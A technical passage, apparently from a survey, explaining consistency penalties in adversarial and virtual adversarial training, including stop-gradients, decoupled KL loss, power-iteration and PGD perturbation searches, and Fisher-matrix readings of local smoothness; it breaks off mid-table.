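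Because TRADES doesn't hold the clean prediction fixed, it also matters whether the penalty is a cross-entropy or a KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues name cross-entropy as the loss in their experiments with several classes, but later papers usually describe the penalty as a KL divergence. The cross-entropy −Σ p log q equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which measures how spread out the clean prediction is. If P were held fixed, its entropy would be constant and the two losses would have identical gradients. Since P can change, minimising the cross-entropy also pushes the clean prediction to be less spread out. In the running example, switching from KL to cross-entropy changes the clean-side gradient from +0.161 to −0.036, so the penalty now slightly raises the network's confidence on the clean input.

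In SMART, as Jiang and colleagues write it, neither prediction in J is held fixed, so the clean side receives the large push in the last row of the table. For regression tasks, SMART uses the squared difference, which pushes the two outputs equally hard in opposite directions. A second term partly counteracts the push on the clean side. It is J between the current network's prediction on the clean input and a fixed prediction made with an average of the network's earlier weights. If the consistency penalty starts to flatten the clean predictions, this term pulls them back towards their earlier values.

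The papers define the methods this way, but a program can freeze a prediction without changing the value of the loss, so anyone reproducing a result needs to check the code as well as the formula. One version of J freezes the target separately in each direction. This leaves only the terms q − p and p − q in the gradients, which become −0.300 and +0.300 in the running example instead of −0.730 and +0.461.

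### The decoupled KL loss

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, split KL(P‖Q) into one part for each side. They prove that it has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. One is the cross-entropy −Σ p log q with P frozen, which trains only the perturbed logits. The other is a weighted squared error,

¼ Σⱼₖ pⱼpₖ [ (zⱼ − zₖ) − (z′ⱼ − z′ₖ) ]²

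with the weights pⱼpₖ and the perturbed logits frozen, which trains only the clean ones. It compares the gap between every pair of classes on the two inputs. In the running example the gaps are 2.197 and 0.405, the weight is 0.09, and the gradient for the first clean logit is 0.09 × 1.792 = 0.161, as before. The equivalence applies to gradients only. The two losses add up to 0.696 here, while KL(P‖Q) is 0.226.

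Under this split, a stop-gradient on the clean prediction discards the whole squared-error part. Cui and colleagues regard this as a weakness of knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to match the predictions of a fixed "teacher". The teacher's logits are fixed, so the squared-error part, which would train them, has no effect. They propose letting the squared error train the student's logits as well. In adversarial training, the perturbed prediction corresponds to the student's.

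They describe this as breaking the asymmetry of KL, but its effect is quite different from that of J. In the running example, with both parts at a weight of 1, it changes the gradient on the perturbed side from −0.300 to −0.461 and leaves the clean side at +0.161. This lowers the clean prediction's share of the total push from 35% to 26%, whereas J raises it to 39%.

Cui and colleagues' second change replaces the weights pⱼpₖ, which emphasise the wrong class if the network misclassifies a clean photograph. They compute the new weights from the average prediction over all training images of the true class. The resulting loss, which they call the improved KL loss, needs each image's label to look up the right average, so it cannot be used to train on unlabelled data.

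They tested the changes one at a time. For adversarial training, they used a strengthened version of TRADES on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For distillation, they used ImageNet. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Loss | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 | 71.03 |
| Decoupled KL, same gradients | 62.54 | 30.20 | 71.03 |
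| With squared error training both sides | 62.69 | 30.42 | 71.80 |
| With class averages as well | 65.76 | 31.91 | 71.91 |

The top two rows should differ only by chance, and in adversarial training they differ by 0.33 points on clean images and 0.09 under AutoAttack. Letting the squared error train both predictions adds 0.15 points on clean images and 0.22 under AutoAttack to the decoupled version, which could easily be noise. Most of the improvement in robustness, 1.49 points, comes from the class averages, which are unrelated to which prediction is held fixed.

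The gain on clean images is less certain. Cui and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 65.76% for the improved loss in this comparison but 63.40% in their comparisons across different attacks, although both list the same 31.91% accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES has a clean accuracy of 62.87%, so the gain is either about three points or about half a point.

The pattern reverses in distillation, where the squared error contributes 0.77 points and the class averages contribute 0.11. This makes sense because the squared error previously had no effect there. It also pushes the student in much the same direction as the cross-entropy, so the change acts partly like a larger weight on the existing loss.

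Cui and colleagues argue that dropping either part of KL can hurt performance. Virtual adversarial training drops the squared-error part, and Miyato and colleagues found that this helped. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since Miyato and colleagues measured ordinary generalisation, while Cui and colleagues measured accuracy under attack and in distillation. They also improved distillation by giving the student the missing squared-error part while keeping the teacher fixed.

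Another of their experiments varied the weights in the improved loss. Raising the coefficient of the squared error from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 67.5% to 65.1%, while accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 31.3% and 31.9%. Raising the weight on the cross-entropy from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.0% to 31.9%. This fits the idea that clean accuracy falls when the penalty moves the clean prediction, because only the squared error moves it directly. The evidence is indirect, however, because the squared error in this version also moves the perturbed prediction. Setting its coefficient to zero would leave exactly the frozen-target penalty of virtual adversarial training, but the experiment tested no value below 3.

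These experiments test which logits receive which part of the gradient, and none of them replaces KL(P‖Q) with KL(Q‖P). A follow-up, *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, again lets the extra part train the student and introduces a smoother weight function to ease convergence for classes to which the teacher gives high probability.

### Unequal weights in the two directions

*RegMix* comes closer to testing the direction. It starts from a fast form of adversarial training that penalises the squared difference between the predictions at the start and end of the attack. Both inputs are perturbed, so neither prediction is a clean one. *RegMix* replaces the squared difference with KL divergence in both directions, weighted unequally, on the reasoning that one prediction should have the main role and the other a supporting one. On CIFAR-10 the weights are 50 for KL(final‖initial) and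 20 for KL(initial‖final).

With an 18-layer network, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack rose from 56.1% to 56.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 49.5% to 49.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.4%. These changes are small, and the unequal weights may not have contributed to them, because the new loss also replaces squared error with KL and changes the overall strength of the penalty. A fair test would need a run with equal weights and a run with the two weights swapped, and *RegMix* reports neither.

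It is also unclear which direction got the larger weight. By the usual convention, the distribution written first is the target, so the formula makes the final prediction the target of the main term. But in the accompanying explanation, the target is the initial prediction.

The gradients suggest that exchanging the weights would have had little effect. Suppose the initial prediction is 0.9 and the final one is 0.6. The initial prediction receives 40% of the combined gradient magnitude with the published weights and 37% with the weights exchanged. Each term moves both predictions, so giving one direction a larger weight does not hold either prediction fixed, whereas a stop-gradient would.

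An extended version adds KL(final‖clean) with a weight of 20 and again holds no prediction fixed. Accuracy rose to 57.5% under PGD and 49.9% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell to 80.1%. On CIFAR-100, the same addition lowered clean accuracy from 56.1% to 53.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.15 points. A term that pushes the clean prediction directly towards the perturbed one would be expected to lower clean accuracy. But extra consistency penalties often lower it too, and there is no run with the clean prediction held fixed for comparison.

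### A separate network for the clean prediction

In *D2R*, the guide network makes the prediction for the clean image, and the target network, which is meant to become robust, makes the prediction for the perturbed one. The label loss trains only the guide, on clean images, so the target network learns the correct classes from the guide's predictions. The two networks have separate weights, so updating one doesn't change the other's prediction, whereas updating a shared bias in a single network changes both.

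The guide's predictions can still move toward the target network's, since training minimises the combined loss over the weights of both networks. *D2R* compares this arrangement with a guide that is trained beforehand and then fixed, using 18-layer guides in both cases. On CIFAR-10, the target network was more robust to PGD attacks when the guide kept learning. This is evidence against fixing the clean prediction throughout training. It is weaker evidence about a stop-gradient, which fixes the prediction only within one step and recomputes it from updated weights at the next. A guide that learns alongside the target network also gives it easier predictions to match early on, which may explain the benefit without any gradient flowing from the target network to the guide.

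For clean inputs, *D2R* adds a term that uses the asymmetry of KL explicitly. With G for the guide's clean prediction and T for the target network's, it is

| KL(T‖G) − KL(G‖T) |

This term is a poor measure of disagreement. If the guide gives a class 0.9 and the target network gives it 0.1, both divergences are 1.76 and the term is zero, even though the networks predict opposite answers. If the target network gives the class 0.2, training can reduce the term by moving that prediction to 0.1, further from the guide, so the rest of the loss has to prevent this.

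The term's gradient reaches both networks whatever the sign of the difference inside the bars, because both predictions appear in both divergences. Its stated purpose is to alternate, training only the target network when the difference is positive and only the guide when it is negative, but that would require a stop-gradient that switches between the two predictions according to the sign. *D2R* reports better robustness with this additional loss than without it, but that comparison does not exchange KL(G‖T) for KL(T‖G) in the penalty on perturbed inputs.

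## How is the worst perturbation found?

Gradient ascent on a consistency penalty can't start at r = 0, because there is no direction of steepest increase to follow there. The divergence is zero at r = 0 and can never be negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to the perturbed logits, qₖ − pₖ, is also zero, because the two predictions are identical until the input changes. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the gradient of its label loss is normally not zero on the clean input.

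A search for the largest divergence therefore has to start from a small random nudge. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes a case where the nudge was too small. The networks in this case choose actions from observations, and training penalizes the KL divergence between their action probabilities for true and perturbed observations. An earlier search for the worst observation started exactly at the true one and relied on random noise, added at every step, to move away from it. A bug in the original code made this noise far too weak early in training, so the search stayed close to the true observation, where the gradient is zero. Most later code for this family of methods builds on the original and has the same bug.

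### Power iteration

Virtual adversarial training uses the following search:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at r = ξd, where ξ is a very small number.
3. Divide this gradient by its length, and use the result as the new d.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have run K times, then return r = εd.

(The pseudocode in the 2017 paper leaves out the factor ε in the last step, but the equations include it.)

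To see why this works, consider the divergence very close to the clean input. Its value and its gradient are both zero there, so the leading term is quadratic:

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the input values. For a direction d of length 1, the number dᵀHd is the curvature along d, and a perturbation of length ε in that direction causes a divergence of about ½ε² times the curvature. The worst direction is therefore the one with the most curvature, which is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue (the direction that H stretches most without turning).

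For CIFAR-10, H has 3,072 × 3,072 entries, or about 9.4 million, for each image, and finding its eigenvectors directly would take far too long. The search uses gradients instead and never computes H. The gradient of ½ rᵀHr is Hr, so the gradient at r = ξd is about ξHd, and dividing it by its length removes the ξ. Each round therefore multiplies d by H and rescales the result, a procedure called power iteration. Each multiplication stretches the part of d along the worst direction more than the other parts, so d gradually turns towards that direction.

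Suppose there are two input values, H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the random start is d = (0.6, 0.8). The curvature along d is 4 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 2.08. Multiplying d by H gives (2.4, 0.8), which rescales to (0.949, 0.316), with a curvature of 3.70. A second round gives (0.997, 0.083), with a curvature of 3.98, close to the maximum of 4. An unlucky start such as (0.1, 0.995) takes longer, with the curvature rising from 1.03 to 1.42, 3.16 and 3.93 over three rounds.

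The step ξ has to be small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, but large enough not to be lost to rounding. Miyato and colleagues used 10⁻⁶ in all their 2017 experiments. Spread over 3,072 input values, a perturbation of that length changes each one by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Standard 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so most such changes to bright pixels would disappear if the network received unprocessed colour values at that precision. Andam and colleagues suggest values such as 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵ instead. One can also compute Hd exactly, without ξ. Miyato and colleagues mentioned this in 2015 but decided against it because it was awkward in some of the software of the time.

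### Why one step can be enough

Virtual adversarial training normally uses K = 1. A short derivation explains why this can work so well. Let C be the number of classes, and let W be the table of rates at which each of the C logits changes with each input value. Let S be the table of rates at which each probability changes with each logit, with pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pₖpⱼ elsewhere. A small perturbation r changes the logits by Wr and the probabilities by SWr. This change in the probabilities is q − p, which is also the gradient with respect to the perturbed logits. Multiplying it by the transpose of W converts it into a gradient with respect to the input, so

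H = WᵀSW

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so S, and therefore H, has rank at most C − 1. This means the divergence has curvature in at most C − 1 perpendicular directions and is flat in the others. With ten classes, that is at most 9 directions out of 3,072. A random d lies almost entirely in the flat directions, and a single multiplication by H removes that part.

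With two classes, the divergence curves along only one direction, g, in which the gap between the two logits grows fastest. Hd is a nonzero multiple of g for any d that is not perpendicular to g, so one step finds the exact worst perturbation under the quadratic approximation, and further steps don't change it. A random perturbation of the same length would cause, on average, only 1/3,072 of the maximum divergence.

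Experiments also suggest that one power iteration is enough. Miyato and colleagues found that the penalty rose sharply when they went from random perturbations to one power iteration, then levelled off with more iterations. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four, with standard deviations between runs of 0.16 to 0.38 points. The similar error rates are weak evidence on their own, because training may not need the exact worst perturbation, but the levelling-off of the penalty is more direct evidence.

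Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue of H must have been much larger than the second in their experiments, and warn that this may not be true for every dataset and model. Even when the gap is small, the limit on the rank helps, because it leaves only a few directions for power iteration to search. But the limit is much weaker for ImageNet or for a language model, where C is far larger.

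*Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) still uses one-step power iteration, applying it to radio signals. It argues that one step effectively aligns the perturbation with the dominant eigenvector. With more than two classes, this depends on the eigenvalues and on a reasonably lucky starting direction.

### Projected gradient steps

Power iteration uses the curvature at the clean input to choose a direction, then takes a single step of length ε. This is accurate for small ε, but the ε that works best for training may not be small. On CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues describe the perturbed images at their best ε as "on the verge of total corruption". PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can account for how the network behaves farther from the clean input.

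TRADES uses this kind of search. Zhang and colleagues first add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every colour value, because the gradient at the clean image is zero. For CIFAR-10, they then take ten steps, each of which changes a colour value by 0.007, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative. After each step, the projection cuts any change larger than ε = 0.031 back to that limit. Ten steps can move a value by up to 0.07, slightly more than the 0.062 between the two extremes, so a value that starts off in the wrong direction can still cross to the other side. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the main experiments use ε = 0.3, they take 40 steps of 0.01.

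The first of these steps is close to a power iteration. At the noisy starting point, the gradient is about H times the noise, and the step takes the gradient's sign instead of dividing by its length. Sign steps suit the l∞ norm because they use the full allowance for every input value. Common settings have hardly changed since 2019. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) still uses a radius of 8/255 (about 0.031), with ten steps of 2/255 for its standard attack. Its version of TRADES still searches by maximising the KL term.

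SMART takes only one step, in the space of word embeddings. Jiang and colleagues start with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation, 10⁻⁵, equals the radius ε of the l∞ ball. They divide the gradient of the symmetrised KL divergence by its largest entry, multiply it by a step size of 10⁻³ and project the result back into the ball. Because the step size is 100 times the radius, any entry with a gradient of more than a few per cent of the largest one ends up at the edge of the ball, and the outcome is nearly the same as a sign step.

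### What the search costs

Ordinary training needs one forward pass to compute the prediction and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each search step adds one more of each. The final perturbed input also needs a forward pass, plus a backward pass to update the weights. A method with K search steps therefore needs about K + 2 passes in each direction for a labelled input, if the program computes the clean prediction once and reuses it.

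| Method | Search steps | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty with random noise | none | 2 | 2 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| SMART | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| TRADES on CIFAR-10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| TRADES on MNIST | 40 | 42 | 42 |

SMART needs an extra forward pass for its second term, which uses an average of earlier weights. Virtual adversarial training needs only two backward passes for an unlabelled image. The counts agree with the papers' figures. Miyato and colleagues report that virtual adversarial training takes no more than three times as much computation as ordinary training, and Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

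### Cheaper searches

Several methods reduce this computation by reusing work. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two of them. FreeAT uses a single backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and YOPO avoids most passes through the whole network by approximating the search in the first layer. Zhang and colleagues mention two such algorithms that solve the TRADES objective with negligible extra computation.

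Another option is to run a thorough search on fewer images. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) perturbs only images near the decision boundary, or those that matter most for the weight update. It uses this approach instead of stopping the search early for individual images, because stopping early may leave hard images with perturbations that are too weak.

The method that takes the least computation is a single large step along the sign of the gradient. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) notes that one step is often not enough to find effective attack points. In adversarial training, using one step can also lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises.

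Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, trace this collapse to perturbations that always have the same length. They trained a network with one-step perturbations of 8/255 and tested it at other lengths. After the collapse, it was accurate at 6/255 but much less accurate at 2/255. The network had learned to handle the points that the search reached but not the space between those points and the clean image.

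SORA adjusts the maximum step size during training. It compares the gradient at the start of the step with the gradient at the end, which the weight update computes anyway. If the two differ a lot, the loss is strongly curved, and SORA lowers the maximum for the next batch. It draws a separate random step size, up to this maximum, for each colour value. On a set of medical images, the resulting network classified 35.5% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 1.9% for a one-step method that relies on stronger random noise. The gap was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, at 18.6% against 15.5%. In a separate test on the medical images, removing the adaptive step size reduced accuracy under a ten-step attack from 45.6% to 17.2%.

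These experiments used a label loss, so they don't show that one-step consistency penalties collapse in the same way. They might, though, because virtual adversarial training also uses perturbations of a fixed length. With two classes, the direction hardly varies either, since the search always returns g or its opposite.

### Searching over text

A language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A search can't add 0.007 to a token, and there is no gradient with respect to the choice of token. SMART avoids this problem by perturbing the tokens' embeddings, which can change by any small amount. However, a perturbed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any real token, so the network learns to be stable for inputs that no one could type.

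The alternative is to replace whole words. Park and colleagues do this by estimating the effect of each replacement from the gradient. If e(w) is the embedding of the current word, e(w′) that of a candidate and g the gradient of the divergence with respect to the current embedding, the estimated increase is

(e(w′) − e(w)) · g

The gradient is zero here too, and a random nudge is less convenient when the search moves between whole words. Park and colleagues instead use a "sharpened" clean prediction as the target. They raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale, with T = 0.5 for classifying texts by topic. A clean prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives a target of (0.988, 0.012). The unperturbed prediction then differs from its target, so the gradient for the first logit is 0.9 − 0.988 = −0.088 instead of zero.

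Sharpening also makes the estimate favour replacements that make the network less confident in its leading class. A replacement that makes the network more confident lowers the sharpened divergence at first, although it raises the original divergence. If the network gives two classes exactly 0.5 each, sharpening has no effect and the gradient is zero again.

The rest of the procedure keeps the text readable. The search picks 25% of the tokens at random. For each one, a masked language model, trained to fill in missing words, proposes the ten candidates that fit best. The search then picks the candidate with the highest estimated increase in divergence for each token and makes all the replacements at once. In a 20-token sentence, five tokens change, which allows 100,000 combinations, but the method scores only 50 individual replacements, all from one gradient. It therefore ignores how the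 replacements interact and assumes that the divergence changes linearly from one word to another. A replacement that fits well can still change the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit in many of the same places.

Despite these approximations, the search gives higher accuracy than choosing at random from the same candidates. With ten labelled news articles per topic, accuracy was 86.2% with the search, 83.8% with a uniformly random choice and 84.8% with a random choice weighted by the masked model's probabilities. With 2,500 labelled articles per topic, the search led by only about half a percentage point.

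### Every search gives a lower bound

A search returns a perturbation within the perturbation set, so the divergence it finds can't exceed the true maximum. It can be much smaller, even in the two-class case, where one power iteration solves the quadratic approximation exactly. Suppose the clean prediction is (0.9, 0.1) and a perturbation of length ε along g can change the gap between the logits by 2 in either direction. The quadratic approximation gives a divergence of 0.18 both ways. The actual KL divergence is 0.11 when the gap widens, which raises the 0.9 to 0.985, and 0.29 when it narrows, which lowers the 0.9 to 0.549. Because the approximation gives both directions the same value, the random starting direction determines which one power iteration returns. Half the time, it returns the widening direction, whose divergence is little more than a third of the maximum. Testing both εd and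 −εd would fix this example with one more forward pass.

PGD can also get stuck at a perturbation that isn't the worst one. For example, with two input values, a radius of 1 in the l∞ norm, and a Hessian with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, rᵀHr is 6 at the corner (1, −1) but only 2 at (1, 1). If the search starts from a tiny perturbation in the direction (0.6, 0.5), both components of the gradient are positive, so sign steps lead to (1, 1). The gradient still points outward there, so the search stays. About one random start in five ends at (1, 1) or the equally poor corner (−1, −1). For a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation set has 2³⁰⁷² corners, too many for any search to check. Restarting from several random points helps, but each restart takes as much computation as the first search.

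A low penalty during training may therefore mean either that the network is stable or that the search missed the perturbations that change its prediction. A miss is more likely when the search saves time by carrying its perturbations over from one batch to the next. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) does this in a different setting, where the perturbations are applied inside a language model and the search takes three steps per batch. The paper acknowledges that training might trap the search in a local extremum and make the loss useless, so it evaluates the result with fresh perturbations and more steps.

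Convex relaxation gives an upper bound on the divergence by computing limits on each network output that provably hold for every perturbation in the set. Andam and colleagues tracked this bound alongside two searches while training networks that choose actions. One power iteration found larger divergences than ten noisy gradient steps, with about a tenth of the computation, so it gives the better estimate of the maximum. But they report a huge gap between the noisy search and the upper bound. The true maximum lies between the two, and we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from a weak search and how much from a loose bound.

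## In what sense does the largest divergence measure local smoothness?

When the inner maximisation succeeds, it finds the largest divergence within each input's perturbation set. Two groups of researchers treat this value as a measure of how smooth the network is near that input, but describe it in different terms.

Miyato and colleagues introduced the term local distributional smoothness (LDS) in 2015. They defined it as minus the largest KL divergence within an l₂ ball of radius ε, so LDS was never above zero and a higher value meant a smoother network. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues dropped the minus sign and called the result a "negative measure" of smoothness. One passage of the 2017 paper still follows the old sign, describing a network as smoother because its average LDS was higher than the baseline's. From here on, LDS has no minus sign, so a smaller value means a smoother network.

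Jiang and colleagues write that the SMART penalty is "essentially measuring the local Lipschitz continuity" of the network, with the symmetrised KL divergence J as the metric. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some constant times the change in its input. The smallest such constant is the Lipschitz constant, and a local Lipschitz constant covers only inputs near a given point. Jiang and colleagues also compare their penalty to local shift sensitivity, a measure from 1960s robust statistics of how strongly an estimate depends on the value of a single data point.

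LDS is a definition, so it can't be false, though it may fit the ordinary idea of smoothness well or badly. The Lipschitz claim relates the penalty to another quantity, so we can check it.

### Invariance to parametrisation

LDS depends on the network's predictions, not on how its weights produce them. Suppose part of a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Setting a = b = 1 gives the same output for every input as setting a = 2 and b = 0.5, so LDS is also the same. Weight decay, a common penalty, depends on the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second.

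In 2015, Miyato and colleagues made this point with linear regression. If the model predicts a normal distribution with mean θᵀx and variance σ², LDS is ε²‖θ‖²/(2σ²) at every input, which has the same form as weight decay. But we can write the same family of models by replacing θ with θ³, where each entry is cubed. Weight decay on the new parameters still penalises ‖θ‖², which now favours different predictions. LDS becomes proportional to ‖θ³‖² and favours the same predictions as before.

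This invariance applies to the best solution, but gradient steps still depend on the parametrisation, so two equivalent networks can follow different paths in training. LDS also depends on the units of the input. If colour values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same ε allows perturbations only 1/255 as large relative to the colour range.

### The input Fisher matrix

For a small perturbation r, the KL divergence is about ½ rᵀHr. The matrix H equals WᵀSW, where W holds the rates at which the logits change with the input and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Another name for H is the input Fisher matrix, F. Statisticians usually compute Fisher information from derivatives with respect to a model's parameters, but here the derivatives are with respect to the input:

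F = Σₖ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

where gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ.

To see that this is the same matrix, let wₖ be the gradient of logit k. Since log pₖ is zₖ minus the normaliser, and the gradient of the normaliser is the average w̄ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, gₖ is wₖ − w̄. Therefore

F = Σₖ pₖ (wₖ − w̄)(wₖ − w̄)ᵀ = Wᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )W

In the middle expression, F is the variance of a class's logit gradient when the class is drawn at random with probabilities p. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states this as a theorem.

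The logit form of J from earlier, Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ)(zₖ − z′ₖ), leads to the same matrix. A small r changes the logits by Wr and the probabilities by SWr, and multiplying the two changes class by class gives

J ≈ rᵀWᵀSWr = rᵀFr

For a small perturbation, J, the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the original and perturbed predictions, is approximately the variance of the logit changes across classes, with each class weighted by its original predicted probability. For example, if the logits are 2, 1 and 0 and a perturbation lowers the first by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.1, the variance is 0.0073 and the exact J is 0.0076.

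The two directions of the KL divergence differ only by terms of third order and higher in r, so for small perturbations each is about half of J. LDS and the SMART penalty then measure the same thing, apart from a factor of 2 and the choice of norm.

Among perturbations of l₂ length ε, rᵀFr is largest along the eigenvector of F with the largest eigenvalue, λ_max (which has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ). So

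largest J ≈ ε² λ_max and largest KL ≈ ½ ε² λ_max

The penalty's contribution to the loss is then proportional to λε²λ_max. This is why Miyato and colleagues could tune ε alone.

*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) perturbs images along the same eigenvector to fool classifiers, and *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) proposes a defence that reduces λ_max.

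For a classifier with few classes, one can compute the eigenvector exactly. Wei and colleagues use a matrix whose entry for classes j and k is √(pⱼpₖ) gⱼ·gₖ. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as F but is only 10 × 10 for CIFAR-10, instead of 3,072 × 3,072. Computing it requires the gradient of every class's log-probability. They then replace each entry of the eigenvector with its sign and multiply by ε. That step weakens the theoretical argument, because the eigenvector is the best direction for an l₂ ball, while taking the signs gives a corner of an l∞ ball. Like power iteration, their algorithm may also return the weaker of two opposite directions.

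### Largest eigenvalue or trace?

Random perturbations instead measure the average sensitivity over all directions. If r has length ε and a uniformly random direction in d dimensions, the average of rᵀFr is ε² times the trace of F, divided by d. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, so this average equals ε² times the mean eigenvalue of F.

Suppose F has one nonzero eigenvalue of 9 in one network and nine eigenvalues of 1 in another. Random perturbations produce the same average J in both networks, but the worst perturbation produces a J nine times as large in the first as in the second. A ten-class network has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so its trace is between one and nine times λ_max. CIFAR-10 inputs have 3,072 dimensions, so the average J from random perturbations is between 1/3,072 and 1/341 of the largest J at the same small radius.

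A larger weight on the random penalty corrects its overall size but still treats the two networks above as equally smooth. The random penalty is also noisier. In 2017, Miyato and colleagues found that on MNIST its gradient varied up to three times as much, relative to its average, as the gradient of the worst-case penalty. They averaged the gradients from nine random perturbations, which removed most of the difference in noise, and gave the random penalty its best weight. The network trained with the worst-case penalty was still more robust to worst-case perturbations. This supports their view that the maximum itself matters, though the comparison favours the worst-case penalty because it trains against the same kind of perturbation used in the test.

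### Is the penalty a Lipschitz constant?

Very close to the clean input, the Lipschitz interpretation is nearly right. It requires a true metric on predictions whose square is approximately J when the predictions are similar, and the Fisher–Rao distance is one. This distance is twice the angle between the two unit vectors formed by taking the square roots of each prediction's probabilities. For binary predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, it is 0.726, while √J is 0.733. If we measure output changes with this distance and input changes with the l₂ norm, the largest ratio of output change to input change at x approaches √λ_max as the perturbations shrink, so λ_max is the square of a Lipschitz constant in that limit.

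J itself can't serve as the output distance. It violates the triangle inequality, and it shrinks too fast near x. Halving a small perturbation divides J by four, so the ratio of J to ‖r‖ approaches zero for any differentiable network, however sensitive. Taking the square root fixes the scaling but not the triangle inequality. Fortunately √J is never smaller than the Fisher–Rao distance, so an upper bound on J also limits the change in a true metric. (If the logits move in a straight line from one prediction to the other, J is the average squared Fisher–Rao speed along the way, and no path can be shorter than the distance between its ends.)

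The fixed radius is a bigger problem for the claim. A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of output change to input distance, at any distance, while the penalty measures only the largest output change within the ball. Suppose the probability of the leading class falls from 0.9 to 0.845 in the first tenth of the radius and then stays constant. The largest J is 0.0274, so √J/ε is 0.166/ε, but the ratio at a tenth of the radius is ten times as large, 1.66/ε. A small local Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees a small penalty, but the converse is false.

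Some definitions of the local constant are stricter still. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) uses the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, which also includes steep regions between two perturbed inputs. By contrast, λ_max measures only the slope at the centre.

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) lists conditions under which virtual adversarial training becomes a form of Lipschitz regularisation. The divergence must be a metric, such as the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the largest ratio of divergence to perturbation size must always occur at the full radius ε. The KL divergence is not a metric, and training does not enforce the second condition.

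SMART's radius is so small that the second condition hardly matters. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the quadratic approximation should be very accurate, and under that approximation J/‖r‖² is the same at every distance along a given direction. The penalty then measures the slope at the clean input and gives little information about inputs farther away. SMART also uses an l∞ ball as its perturbation set, so the maximum is not ε²λ_max. With two classes, the maximum is p(1 − p)ε² times the squared l₁ norm of the gradient of the logit gap, whereas an l₂ ball would give the squared l₂ norm. In d dimensions, the l∞ maximum can be up to d times as large as the l₂ maximum at the same ε.

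### How confidence can look like smoothness

Logistic regression, a classifier with two classes and one logit wᵀx + b, makes all of these quantities easy to calculate. Its Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, which has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the quadratic approximation to the largest J is

p(1 − p) ε²‖w‖²

Miyato and colleagues give half of this as the approximate LDS of logistic regression.

Suppose p = 0.9 and ε‖w‖ = 0.5, so the worst perturbation moves the logit by 0.5. The quadratic approximation gives 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225. The exact J is 0.0274 if the perturbation points towards the decision boundary and 0.0184 if it points away.

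The factor p(1 − p) shrinks quickly as the network becomes confident. At an input where p is 0.999, the same model has a quadratic value of only 0.00025, a ninetieth of the previous value, even though the logit still moves by 0.5.

*Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this dependence on confidence as an advantage. It proposes λ_max, averaged over a dataset, as a measure of robustness that needs no attack, and describes confident predictions as "stable and robust". This is partly right, because if the weights are the same, the input with p = 0.999 is about three times as far from the boundary as the one with p = 0.9.

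But a network can also become more confident without moving its boundary. Multiplying w and b by 3.14 raises the prediction of 0.9 to 0.999. Every input keeps the same predicted class and the same distance from the boundary. The table compares the three cases.

| Case | Logit change at radius ε | Quadratic J | Exact J, towards boundary | Exact J, away | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
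| p = 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.0225 | 0.0274 | 0.0184 | 4.4 ε |
| p = 0.999, same weights | 0.50 | 0.00025 | 0.00032 | 0.00020 | 13.8 ε |
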